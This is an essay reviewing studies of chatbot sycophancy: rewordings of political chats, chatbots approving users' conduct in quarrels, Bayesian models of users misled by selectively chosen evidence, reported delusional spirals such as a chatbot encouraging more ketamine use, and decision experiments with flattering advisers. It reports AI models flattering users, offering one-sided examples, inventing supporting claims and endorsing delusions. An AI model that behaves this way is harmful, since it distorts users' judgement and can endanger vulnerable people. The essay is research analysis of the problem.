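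### Rewordings can change the message

The view also assumes that a polite version of a message makes the same point as the original. Argyle and colleagues tested this by sorting messages into topics, such as background checks or school safety, and found that rewording did not change the mix of topics. This rules out a model that changes the subject but not one that concedes a point, because a message can stay on background checks while softening its position on them.

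Some of GPT-3's sample rewordings in the supplement change the writer's point. One writer claimed that mentally unstable people can get a gun as easily as anyone else. The validating version added "I agree that we don't want mentally unstable people to have guns" and turned the claim into one about mentally *stable* people. In another example, "Not true. We still check backgrounds" became a remark that background checks are pretty thorough.

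Accepted rewordings also contained more hedges, acknowledgements and expressions of agreement than the messages they replaced. Some partners may have felt better about the conversation because their opponent seemed to agree with them more. The reported results don't separate the effects of restating, validating and softening, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from courtesy alone.

Newer models may be better at changing a reply's tone without changing its verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), language models rewrote 100 replies to people who had described a dispute and asked whether they were in the wrong. The rewrites had to sound more receptive while still telling the person they were in the wrong. Receptiveness rose by more than two standard deviations on the study's measure, while the average length barely changed.

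### Polite and rude arguments compared

The second experiment, in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025), tested the style of an argument more directly. The researchers asked 3,303 people in the United States and Britain to write a social media post on the political issue that mattered most to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument to each post, which appeared as a reply from another user, and the participant answered it.

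The researchers varied four elements of the counterargument at random:

- The tone was respectful or disrespectful.
- The writer gave evidence, or expressed an emotion such as anger without giving a reason.
- The writer was open to compromise or thought it unlikely.
- The writer claimed to support the participant's party, claimed to support the other main party, or mentioned no party.

This gives 24 combinations. The model wrote the sentences for each element separately, so that respectful replies would not also contain better evidence. Three people coded the participants' answers. An answer counted as high quality if it gave a clear reason for its position or showed willingness to compromise, and was neither disrespectful nor an attack on a party.

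A respectful tone raised the share of high-quality answers by 9 percentage points, evidence raised it by 6, and openness to compromise raised it by 5. Leaving out any party label added another 4 to 5 points. The model predicted high-quality answers 47% of the time for the best combination and 24% for the worst. Among the roughly 150 people who saw each of those combinations, the figures were 47% and 29%, so "doubling" slightly overstates the observed difference.

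People mostly answered in kind, with rude messages drawing more rude replies and offers of compromise drawing more compromise. Rudeness also made a user seem less well informed and their arguments weaker. Evidence and openness to compromise still helped when the tone was disrespectful.

To measure opinions, Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues showed participants a strongly worded version of their own position and asked how much they agreed with it and how certain they were. None of the four elements changed either answer. Respect and evidence made people more willing to accept that there were valid reasons for disagreeing with them, but no style of argument made them more likely to click a link for more information on the issue, which about half of the participants did.

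This is stronger evidence than the gun-policy experiment provides. The questions showed which way opinions moved, because anyone moving towards the other side should have agreed less with a strong statement of their own view. The comparison of tones was also more sensitive, with about 1,600 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations. If a respectful tone makes an argument more persuasive to people who care deeply about an issue, its effect in a single message is probably small.

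The experiment found that polite arguments persuaded people no more than rude ones, but because every participant received a counterargument, it can't show whether either kind persuaded anyone. Participants had also chosen the issue they cared about most, and Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that less strongly held opinions might change more. Surprisingly, evidence persuaded people no better than a display of anger. Experiments that separate tone from facts are better suited to finding out why.

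### Political comments after ChatGPT

In both experiments, researchers gave a model precise instructions. Outside a study, people can ask a chatbot to write a whole political comment, and its agreeableness may carry over into what they post. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers scored each comment as liberal or conservative by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress.

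After the release, comments became more civil but politically further apart. Users who had leaned liberal or conservative posted comments that leaned further the same way. The average shift was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% on their side. Toxicity fell enough to move a typical comment to around the least toxic 20%.

Wang and colleagues trace the political shift to comments that showed signs of help from a language model. These comments tended to echo the post they answered, which made replies to people's own side more partisan and replies to the other side more moderate, though the second effect was much smaller. Civility improved even in comments that people seemed to have written themselves. Similarly, unassisted messages became less toxic in the gun-policy chats.

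If this explanation is right, the gun-policy experiment left out the riskier situation, a conversation between people who already agree. It paired only people who disagreed, so a rewording that leaned towards the other person's view could only bring them closer. On real platforms, people spend much of their time replying to allies, and an assistant that validates the previous message could make those exchanges more one-sided.

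The Reddit study is much weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. The researchers had to guess which comments a model had helped to write from features such as length and predictability. ChatGPT was also released just after the 2022 midterm elections, which could have affected the results, although tests did not support that explanation. Above all, the study measured what people posted, and someone who pastes in a model's one-sided comment may hold the same opinion as before.

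### Is an unchanged opinion a success?

Argyle and colleagues find the lack of attitude change reassuring because it suggests that a model can improve a conversation without manipulating anyone. But they rely on a theory of democratic reciprocity that, in its strongest form as they describe it, includes being open to persuasion by an opponent's reasons. If people listen better and hear good arguments, some of them ought to change their minds. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their finding that better arguments were no more persuasive than worse ones conflicts with deliberative theory.

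One reply is that twelve messages with a stranger are too few to change an opinion that rests on someone's values, and that a fair hearing is worth having anyway. I think a better reply is to drop the requirement that opinions stay the same. Respect depends on the assistant not favouring a side. If courtesy makes people on both sides somewhat more willing to accept a good argument, the arguments still come from the other person, and nobody running the assistant has chosen the outcome.

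That weaker claim is easier to defend in principle, but the gun-policy results don't establish it, because a measure that ignores direction can't show whether the assistant favoured stricter or looser laws. It is also harder to judge whether the partner was respected than whether the writer was, because only the writer could refuse GPT-3's suggestions, and some of what the partner appreciated as listening was GPT-3's wording.

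## The view that validation makes people surer they are right

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually gives only one side of it, and the other person never sees the reply, so they can't answer back as opponents could in the gun-policy chats. In a March 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues argue that chatbots tend to take the user's side, and that people then become surer they were right and less willing to make peace. According to two theoretical papers, even a perfectly logical person could become overconfident in this way.

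The experiments show a clear difference between people whose conduct a chatbot approved of and people whose conduct it condemned, but they can't show how much of that difference came from approval and how much from condemnation.

### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng and colleagues first measured how 11 models responded to three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist for comparison.
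- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's verdict on all of these writers was that they were.
- 6,560 statements that mention a potentially harmful action, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document for a university.

For the forum posts, the models had to give only a verdict. For the other two sets, GPT-4o sorted the replies into four groups: open approval of what the writer did, open disapproval, implicit approval, and neutral or irrelevant. Two trained students who sorted a sample agreed on only 49% of replies across the four groups, but on 84% when they only had to tell open approval from open disapproval. The researchers therefore dropped the last two groups and reported open approval as a share of the remaining replies.

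| Messages | People who approved | Models, average | Models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 77–94% |
| Posts judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% | 18–79% |
| Harmful actions | No comparison | 47% | 22–71% |

According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure is a difference in percentage points. On requests for advice, the models' rate was 87% and the human rate was 39%, a gap of 48 points, so the models approved about 120% more often. On the forum posts, the human rate was zero by design, so a percentage increase is undefined. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) says that the 49% covers these two sets, and their gaps of 48 and 51 points average roughly that number. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the gaps for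 individual models in percentage points, but repeats the headline figure as a plain percentage.

The headline figure therefore understates the gap if it is read as a relative increase. It also leaves out implicit and neutral replies, which made up between 57% and 86% of the models' replies to requests for advice and 68% of people's. When those replies are included, using the counts in the October 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the average model openly approved in 25% of replies and openly disapproved in 3%, while people approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. The gap is widest for disapproval, which people expressed about six times as often as the average model. Two of the smaller models openly approved no more often than people.

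Even approving replies rarely told users outright that they were right. In an example from Stanford, someone had pretended to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years. The model answered that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

The 51% on the forum posts is close to the 50% that a model picking verdicts at random would score. It shows that many models did not follow the forum's judgement. Showing that they lean towards the writer would also require their verdicts on posts where the forum sided with the writer. When the models could answer freely, they approved in 56% of the replies that took a clear position. Individual models ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so today's chatbots may score differently.

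In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people. Meng accepted that the experiments show cause and effect, but doubted that popular online comments represent how people respond to each other in ordinary life. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng as saying that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." A friend may well be gentler than a stranger on a forum set up to judge people.

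In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is right, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, sometimes all at once. They had used outsiders with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many users expect a neutral opinion, and paid online judges gave similar results. They left open whether friends' responses would be closer to the chatbots'. The choice of baseline affects the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but not the experiments on users, which compare one chatbot reply with another.

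### Three experiments on quarrels

In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes and imagined being the person who wrote it. In one, a man had told his relatives about his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Forum readers had judged all four writers in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writers. Half the participants read GPT-4o's approving reply. The other half read a version GPT-4o had rewritten to reach the forum's verdict, using the forum's arguments.

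Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They rated, from 1 to 7, how right their behaviour had been and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The last three ratings formed a single score for willingness to repair the relationship.

The second experiment repeated this with 801 people and told some of them that the reply came from a person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The participants didn't know which version they had.

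| Experiment | Felt in the right: disapproving reply | Felt in the right: approving reply | Willing to repair: disapproving reply | Willing to repair: approving reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style varied | 3.3 | 5.3 (+62%) | 5.2 | 3.8 (−28%) |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 3.6 | 5.1 (+43%) | 4.9 | 3.9 (−21%) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 4.1 | 5.1 (+25%) | 4.7 | 4.2 (−10%) |

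The percentages are published figures. The averages are calculated from those percentages and the published differences, and could be off by about 0.1. Points on the scale are a better guide to size than percentages, which depend on the number the scale starts at. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, the 62% would become 90%.

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own disputes. The groups differed by about one point in how right they felt and half a point in their willingness to repair the relationship, or roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. People who lived through a quarrel know more about it than the chatbot does and have had time to form a view, whereas someone who has just read a stranger's story has little besides the reply on which to base a judgment. The live chat therefore better reflects ordinary use, and its effects are still large for a single conversation.

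In their messages to the other person, 75% of people who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. This is limited evidence of behaviour, because the messages were written for the imagined disputes and nobody sent them. The instructions also asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which made it easy to repeat the reply's argument. Nobody followed up with people after the live chats to see whether they made peace.

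An exploratory analysis of the live chats suggests one reason for the difference. The approving chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did. It was also far less likely to suggest how that person might see things, doing so in fewer than 10% of its messages. A chatbot might therefore weaken people's wish to apologise by leaving the other person out, even if it praised nobody. The experiment can't test this separately, because the two chatbots also gave different verdicts.

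### Approval, condemnation and the missing middle

None of the three experiments had a group that received a neutral reply or no reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as implicit approval. They also didn't ask people before the chat how right they felt. The gap in the live chats therefore came almost entirely from condemnation if people usually start by rating their own side of a quarrel at about 5 out of 7, and almost entirely from approval if they start at about 4.

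The researchers also gave the participants' conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, and these models approved of users' actions about as often as the approving chatbot had. So the experiment does show roughly what would happen if developers replaced the chatbots of 2025 with ones that firmly disapproved. People would feel less in the right and be more willing to apologise.

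It is less clear that this would be an improvement. In the imagined disputes, at least the forum thought the writer was wrong. For the live chats, the researchers sought out conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. The disapproving chatbot condemned the user whatever had happened. Some people who felt no need to apologise after talking to the approving chatbot may therefore have been right, and some who felt they should apologise after talking to the disapproving one may have done nothing wrong. The paper's title refers to "prosocial intentions", and a readiness to apologise is usually prosocial, but it isn't always a sign of better judgement.

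The experiments also provide little evidence about validation in the narrower sense of acknowledging a feeling. Both versions of the live chatbot had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate. They differed in whether they approved of what the user had done. Moral approval made people surer they were right, relative to the alternative, but a chatbot that says "I can see why that hurt" without taking sides might not have the same effect.

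All the participants lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. Cheng and colleagues caution that the results may not apply in places with different expectations about apology and blame.

### Warm wording, source labels and trust

A friendly tone made no detectable difference to how people judged themselves. In the first experiment, half the replies sounded like a close friend ("Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong") and half were formal. Among people who read a disapproving reply, warmth changed the rating of how right they felt by 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.47). Approval had about the same effect in either style. These intervals don't rule out an effect of up to about half a point, but that is small next to the two-point effect of approval.

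Telling people where the reply came from also made no detectable difference to how much its approval affected their judgements. In the second experiment, people trusted the reply more and rated its quality higher when they believed that a person had written it, but approval influenced them about equally when they didn't, so people can apparently accept an adviser's verdict even when they think less of the adviser.

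People who saw the adviser as more objective responded more strongly to approval. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a reputation for objectivity makes sycophancy more harmful. But they didn't assign people to see the adviser as objective, and people may call an adviser objective because they have just accepted its verdict. There is firmer evidence that users described the approving and disapproving live chatbots as objective about equally often. In written comments, 7% of people who talked to the approving chatbot called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one.

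People also preferred the approving replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality across the three experiments. Where the paper gives percentages for trust, people trusted the approving chatbot's competence 6–8% more and its moral integrity 6–9% more, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In the live chat, the differences were about half a point on each scale. Here too, the alternative was a chatbot that condemned them, so the differences may partly reflect a dislike of being condemned.

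*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a later experiment that did include a neutral chatbot. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. People usually preferred to take advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale after the sycophantic chatbot than after the neutral one. Feeling understood accounted statistically for more than half of the shift, while greater certainty did not account for it. So becoming surer of themselves may have little to do with why people return to an approving chatbot.

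### How a logical person could be misled

In these quarrels the chatbot gave a verdict, and people may simply have treated it as a second opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a way for confidence to rise when the chatbot supplies only examples. They model the user as a Bayesian reasoner, someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Their argument runs as follows:

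1. The user sees some evidence and forms a hypothesis.
2. The user tells the chatbot about the hypothesis and asks for more evidence.
3. The chatbot supplies examples of the kind one would expect if the hypothesis were true.
4. The user assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the world, and updates on them.

The mistake lies in the fourth step. The examples come from the user's own hypothesis, so they can't help to test it.

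This can mislead someone quickly. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague dislikes her and a 40% chance that he is just busy. He is in fact busy. She expects three in four of his emails to be curt if he dislikes her, and one in four if he is busy.

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is under one explanation as under the other. Carla starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, that her colleague dislikes her. A curt email is three times as likely if he does (0.75 ÷ 0.25), so it triples the odds, and a friendly one divides them by three. She asks a chatbot with access to her inbox to show her four of his emails.

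| How the chatbot picks emails | Typical result | New odds | Carla's belief that he dislikes her |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 curt, 3 friendly | 1.5 × 3 ÷ 27 = 0.17 | 14% |
| To match her suspicion | 3 curt, 1 friendly | 1.5 × 27 ÷ 3 = 13.5 | 93% |

Every email is genuine, and Carla's arithmetic is correct. She ends up at 93% only because she thinks the emails are a random sample.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that people learn nothing, on average, from such a chatbot. Imagine 100 people in Carla's position, each 60% sure that the colleague dislikes them. Sixty tell the chatbot that he dislikes them and 40 tell it that he is busy, and it picks one email to suit each of them. About 55 people see a curt email and become 82% sure that he dislikes them, while 45 see a friendly one and fall to 33%. The average is still 60%, whereas an email picked at random for each person would have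 lowered it to 45%. If the conversations go on long enough, about 60 of the 100 will be almost certain that he dislikes them and about 40 almost certain that he is busy, which still leaves the average at about 60%.

The proof assumes that the user trusts the sample, but not that they are biased or prone to wishful thinking. If Carla realised that the chatbot was choosing emails to suit her, she would learn nothing from them and stay at 60%. Conlon and Schwardmann report that, on average, real users do allow for such selection when making decisions.

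### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed each person the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked what rule the numbers followed. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be correct, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another sequence and they answered again, for three rounds in total.

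All the sequences were supposed to fit the true rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose them:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot, no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

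If someone guessed "goes up by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12, and a contradicting one might show 2, 8, 14. People shown random examples found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot. This comparison was exploratory, but the gap of 24 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The planned comparison, between confirming and contradicting examples, showed no statistically significant difference.

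More people dropped out of the random group than out of the other groups. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. Random examples may have frustrated people, and those who stayed may have been better at puzzles. But even if everyone who left had failed to find the rule, about a quarter of the random group would still have found it, so dropout can't explain most of the gap.

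Results from a fifth group make it less clear that "sycophantic" is the right word for the default chatbot. This group's chatbot had instructions to praise users' thinking and make them feel intelligent, but none about sequences. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, more than with the default chatbot, so the flattery didn't make the puzzle harder. The choice of examples kept people from the answer, and 8, 10, 12 is an obvious way to continue 2, 4, 6 whether or not a chatbot is sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the default model may have interpreted a request for help as a request to verify the guess, or may just have kept its examples consistent with the conversation.

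Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this one also measured confidence before the chatbot supplied any examples of its own. After three rounds, the people who saw confirming examples and those who saw contradicting ones had moved 30 points apart in confidence. About a third of this change came from confidence rising in the confirming group, and the rest from it falling in the contradicting group. The default chatbot raised confidence by only 5 points. If quarrels work the same way, much of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from condemnation lowering people's confidence. But a number puzzle takes five minutes and nobody has a stake in the answer, so the result is at best a hint about how people think of their own behaviour.

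### Spirals of false belief

The conversations that have caused the most alarm were much longer than three rounds. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. After weeks of talking to a chatbot, Torres believed he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine on its advice and cut ties with his family. A support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs.

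Chandra and colleagues asked whether sycophancy alone could produce such a spiral in someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated a user who starts at 50% on a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two answers. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer voices it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of favouring the true answer and a 2 in 5 chance of favouring the false one.
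3. With a probability called π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, with whatever claim best supports the answer the user voiced, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of π from 0 to 1. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

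Each report multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, so a user needs 12 more reports for the false answer than against it to become 99% sure. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is at most (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. A sycophantic chatbot makes it more likely, because a user who leans towards the false answer voices it more often, and the chatbot then supplies more support for it. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users spiralled. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented claims at random also misled users, but less often, and the difference is the effect of telling people what they already think.

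Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts helps, but doesn't solve the problem. Only 40% of all facts favour the false answer, but a truthful chatbot with two facts to choose from can find one that does 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Under the model's rules, a chatbot that is always truthful and always sycophantic would make about 15% of users nearly certain of the false answer. This is like the example of Carla's inbox, except that what she says next now depends on what she has just read.

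Chandra and colleagues then told the user everything about how such chatbots work except the value of π. This user learned to discount a chatbot that agreed too often. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy was so obvious that the user stopped listening. For an informed user, a truthful sycophant was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to spot.

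Informed users still face a small risk. By the rules of probability, someone who starts at even odds and understands how the evidence reaches them will become 99% sure of the false answer at most about once in 99 conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. That is true, but the large effects in their model all come from "ideal" users who calculate correctly but wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial.

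The researchers also call their model an upper limit on how well real people could resist spiraling. That seems too strong, because a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot altogether would reason worse than the simulated user but never spiral. The simulated user also hears from nobody else for 100 rounds. A friend, a doctor or a newspaper would add evidence that doesn't depend on what the user said last, making a spiral less likely. The model may therefore best fit isolated people such as Torres, who had cut himself off from the people most likely to disagree with him.

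Records of real conversations are consistent with the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined chat logs from people with delusional beliefs, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots. But the logs come from conversations that had already gone wrong, so they can't show how often this happens or whether the same people would have developed delusions without a chatbot.

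The theory predicts that knowing about sycophancy largely protects people, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Torres came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him and carried on. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a real dispute with an approving chatbot over eight rounds. Participants saw no label, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or the same warning with a description of the harms. It found that the labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. A simulated user who has the warning works out how much to discount each reply, but real people may find that hard when the reply is a verdict on their own behaviour that they would like to believe.

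## The view that users take the information and discount the flattery

People who ask a chatbot for advice may want approval, but also a calculation or a consideration they had missed. If they expect chatbots to agree with them, they could discount the agreement and still use the information, much as a shopper can learn from a salesperson who knows the product.

The main evidence for this view comes from an experiment by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann. A default chatbot mostly took the user's side, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. This result is well supported for small economic decisions. Whether people were discounting flattery is less clear, because they could also have moved closer together if they believed everything the chatbot said.

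### From leaning to final choice

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each faced ten decisions, picked at random from a set of 30. The set came from an earlier study by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't choose tasks that suited a hypothesis. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on taste or conscience, such as what to pay for coffee or whether to cooperate with a stranger. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the choice could affect real payments.

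One task was the dictator game, a standard test of generosity:

1. The participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers would double that amount, but there was a 10% chance that it would get lost and nobody would receive it.
2. The participant chose a leaning: "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount".
3. A computer randomly assigned the participant to no chat, a default chatbot or a more sycophantic one.
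4. Participants with a chatbot sent it an opening message, which described the task and their leaning unless they edited it. They then chatted for between two and a half and four minutes.
5. The participant chose an amount from $0 to $3.
6. The participant rated how certain they were that this amount, give or take 10 cents, was best for them. They also rated how certain they were that the right amount lay on the same side of $1.50 as their choice.

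Each person went through every condition three or four times, with a different task each time. Both chatbots were told to be friendly and brief, and the more sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". About half the chats used GPT-5.2 and the rest GPT-4o.

To measure how far the chatbots favoured the user, the researchers listed 201 considerations across the tasks. In the dictator game, for example, the doubling is a reason to send more and the risk of loss is a reason to keep the money. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked which considerations the chatbot raised in each of 10,019 conversations. In a sample, Claude agreed with human raters 79% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the raters themselves.

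### Opposite leanings, closer choices

The default chatbot was sycophantic by this measure. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the user's leaning than when it opposed it. It also agreed with users and flattered them, on average, in each of the 30 tasks.

The table shows the average gap, in standard deviations, between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

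| Condition | Considerations on the user's side | Gap in choices | Change from no chat (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 | – |
| Default chatbot | 62% | 0.81 | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.15) |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |

The default chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The choices converged in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the effect was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10) in only ten. Only the coffee task showed even marginally significant divergence.

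Added sycophancy almost eliminated the convergence, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chat. The interval includes only a small divergence, up to 0.04 standard deviations.

Two published conversations illustrate how this can happen, though they are not typical cases. In both, the participant was deciding how much of $3 to put into a fund shared with two strangers and leaned towards giving little. The default chatbot calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver, but also suggested giving 40–50% as a compromise, and the participant gave $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other participant that past disappointments with people were "a valuable guide", and that participant gave nothing.

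The 0.22 figure probably overstates the effect. Three tasks had only two options, so random switching in those tasks brings the groups closer together, because people who already favour an option can only switch away from it. When Conlon and Schwardmann instead used people's certainty about which option was better in those tasks, the convergence fell to about 0.14 standard deviations, which is still too large to plausibly be due to chance.

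People in the chat conditions also had about three extra minutes to think. The extra time by itself is unlikely to explain the result, because the more sycophantic chats lasted just as long and produced almost no convergence. But a comparison with a group that spent three minutes thinking alone would have tested this better.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result. If the chatbot turned out to be sycophantic, 82.3% expected divergence, and only 10% expected convergence at least as large as Conlon and Schwardmann found. The survey had just drawn attention to sycophancy, which may have encouraged them to predict divergence. Most of the few who predicted convergence thought that flattery would backfire and make people reconsider. If that were right, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence,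 but it produced less.

### Better decisions, or just more confident ones?

Convergence is not always an improvement. A rich person and a poor person may have good reasons to give away different amounts, and advice that moved both towards the middle could leave both worse off. The clearest evidence of improvement comes from the seven tasks with a correct answer, where the default chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

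In the other 23 tasks, the main evidence of improvement is that people felt more certain they had made the best choice, but flattery could also cause this. Their certainty rose by 0.13 standard deviations after the default chat and by 0.20 after the more sycophantic one, which gave more one-sided advice.

The more sycophantic chatbot also made people surer that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured. Compared with no chat, it widened the gap between opposite-leaning people on this measure by 0.12 standard deviations, while the default chatbot did not widen it. This supports the view that validation makes people surer they are right, and a chatbot can apparently do this without changing what they choose.

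### Chatbots and users outside the experiment

The result would offer little reassurance if most chatbots were more sycophantic than the experiment's default one. So Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind leading chat products in September 2026.

Every model gave more support than opposition. However, 73.5% were less sycophantic than the default chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. There was no significant trend since 2024. These results cover only the first reply to a question about an economic decision, from models with no stored information about the user. Memory can make chatbots considerably more agreeable, so people's own chatbots may agree with them more than these models did.

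Participants also did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On a 5-point scale, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, and the default chatbot was already agreeable, so they are weak evidence about whether people like agreement in general.

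The experiment suggests that heavy users are no more vulnerable than others. Among people who used AI at least weekly, the default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among less frequent users. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn from experience how much chatbots flatter.

Another explanation, which fits the figures at least as well, is that less frequent users paid less attention to anything the chatbot told them. Added sycophancy reduced convergence by about 0.23 standard deviations among frequent users but only 0.06 among the others. If less frequent users were just more naive about flattery, the added sycophancy should have affected them just as much. They also rated the chats as much less useful. The estimates are imprecise, and people who choose to use AI often may differ in other ways.

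### How a user could subtract the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results with a simple model in which the chatbot has useful but imperfect information about the best choice and shifts its advice towards the user's leaning. A user who knows the usual size of that shift subtracts it and combines what remains with their own view.

Suppose Dana and Eli are deciding how much of $1,000 to put into a stock fund. Dana favours $700 and Eli favours $300. The chatbot's estimate of the best amount is $500, but it shifts its advice by $100 towards each user's view, recommending $600 to Dana and $400 to Eli. Both expect this shift and correct for it, so they work out that the real estimate is $500. If they give that estimate the same weight as their own view, Dana invests $600 and Eli $400. The gap between them falls from $400 to $200, even though each received flattering advice.

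The other rows show what happens when the slant or their expectations change:

| Actual slant | Slant they expect | Advice to Dana and Eli | Advice after discounting | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $600, $400 | $500, $500 | $600, $400 | $200 |
| $300 | $100 | $800, $200 | $700, $300 | $700, $300 | $400 |
| $400 | $100 | $900, $100 | $800, $200 | $750, $250 | $500 |
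| $100 | $0 | $600, $400 | $600, $400 | $650, $350 | $300 |

In general:

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − starting gap]

Here w is the weight users give to the advice (one half in the example). The slant appears twice because it pushes Dana and Eli in opposite directions. If they expect the right amount of slant, it cancels out and only the information remains. If the slant is greater than they expect, the excess misleads them.

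The weight depends on how much the user has to learn and how reliable the advice is:

w = U / (U + A + S)

U, A and S are variances. U measures the user's uncertainty about the best choice, A measures the error in the chatbot's information, and S measures how unpredictable its slant is. If users can't tell how much a chatbot flatters, S is large and they give its advice less weight, including the useful part.

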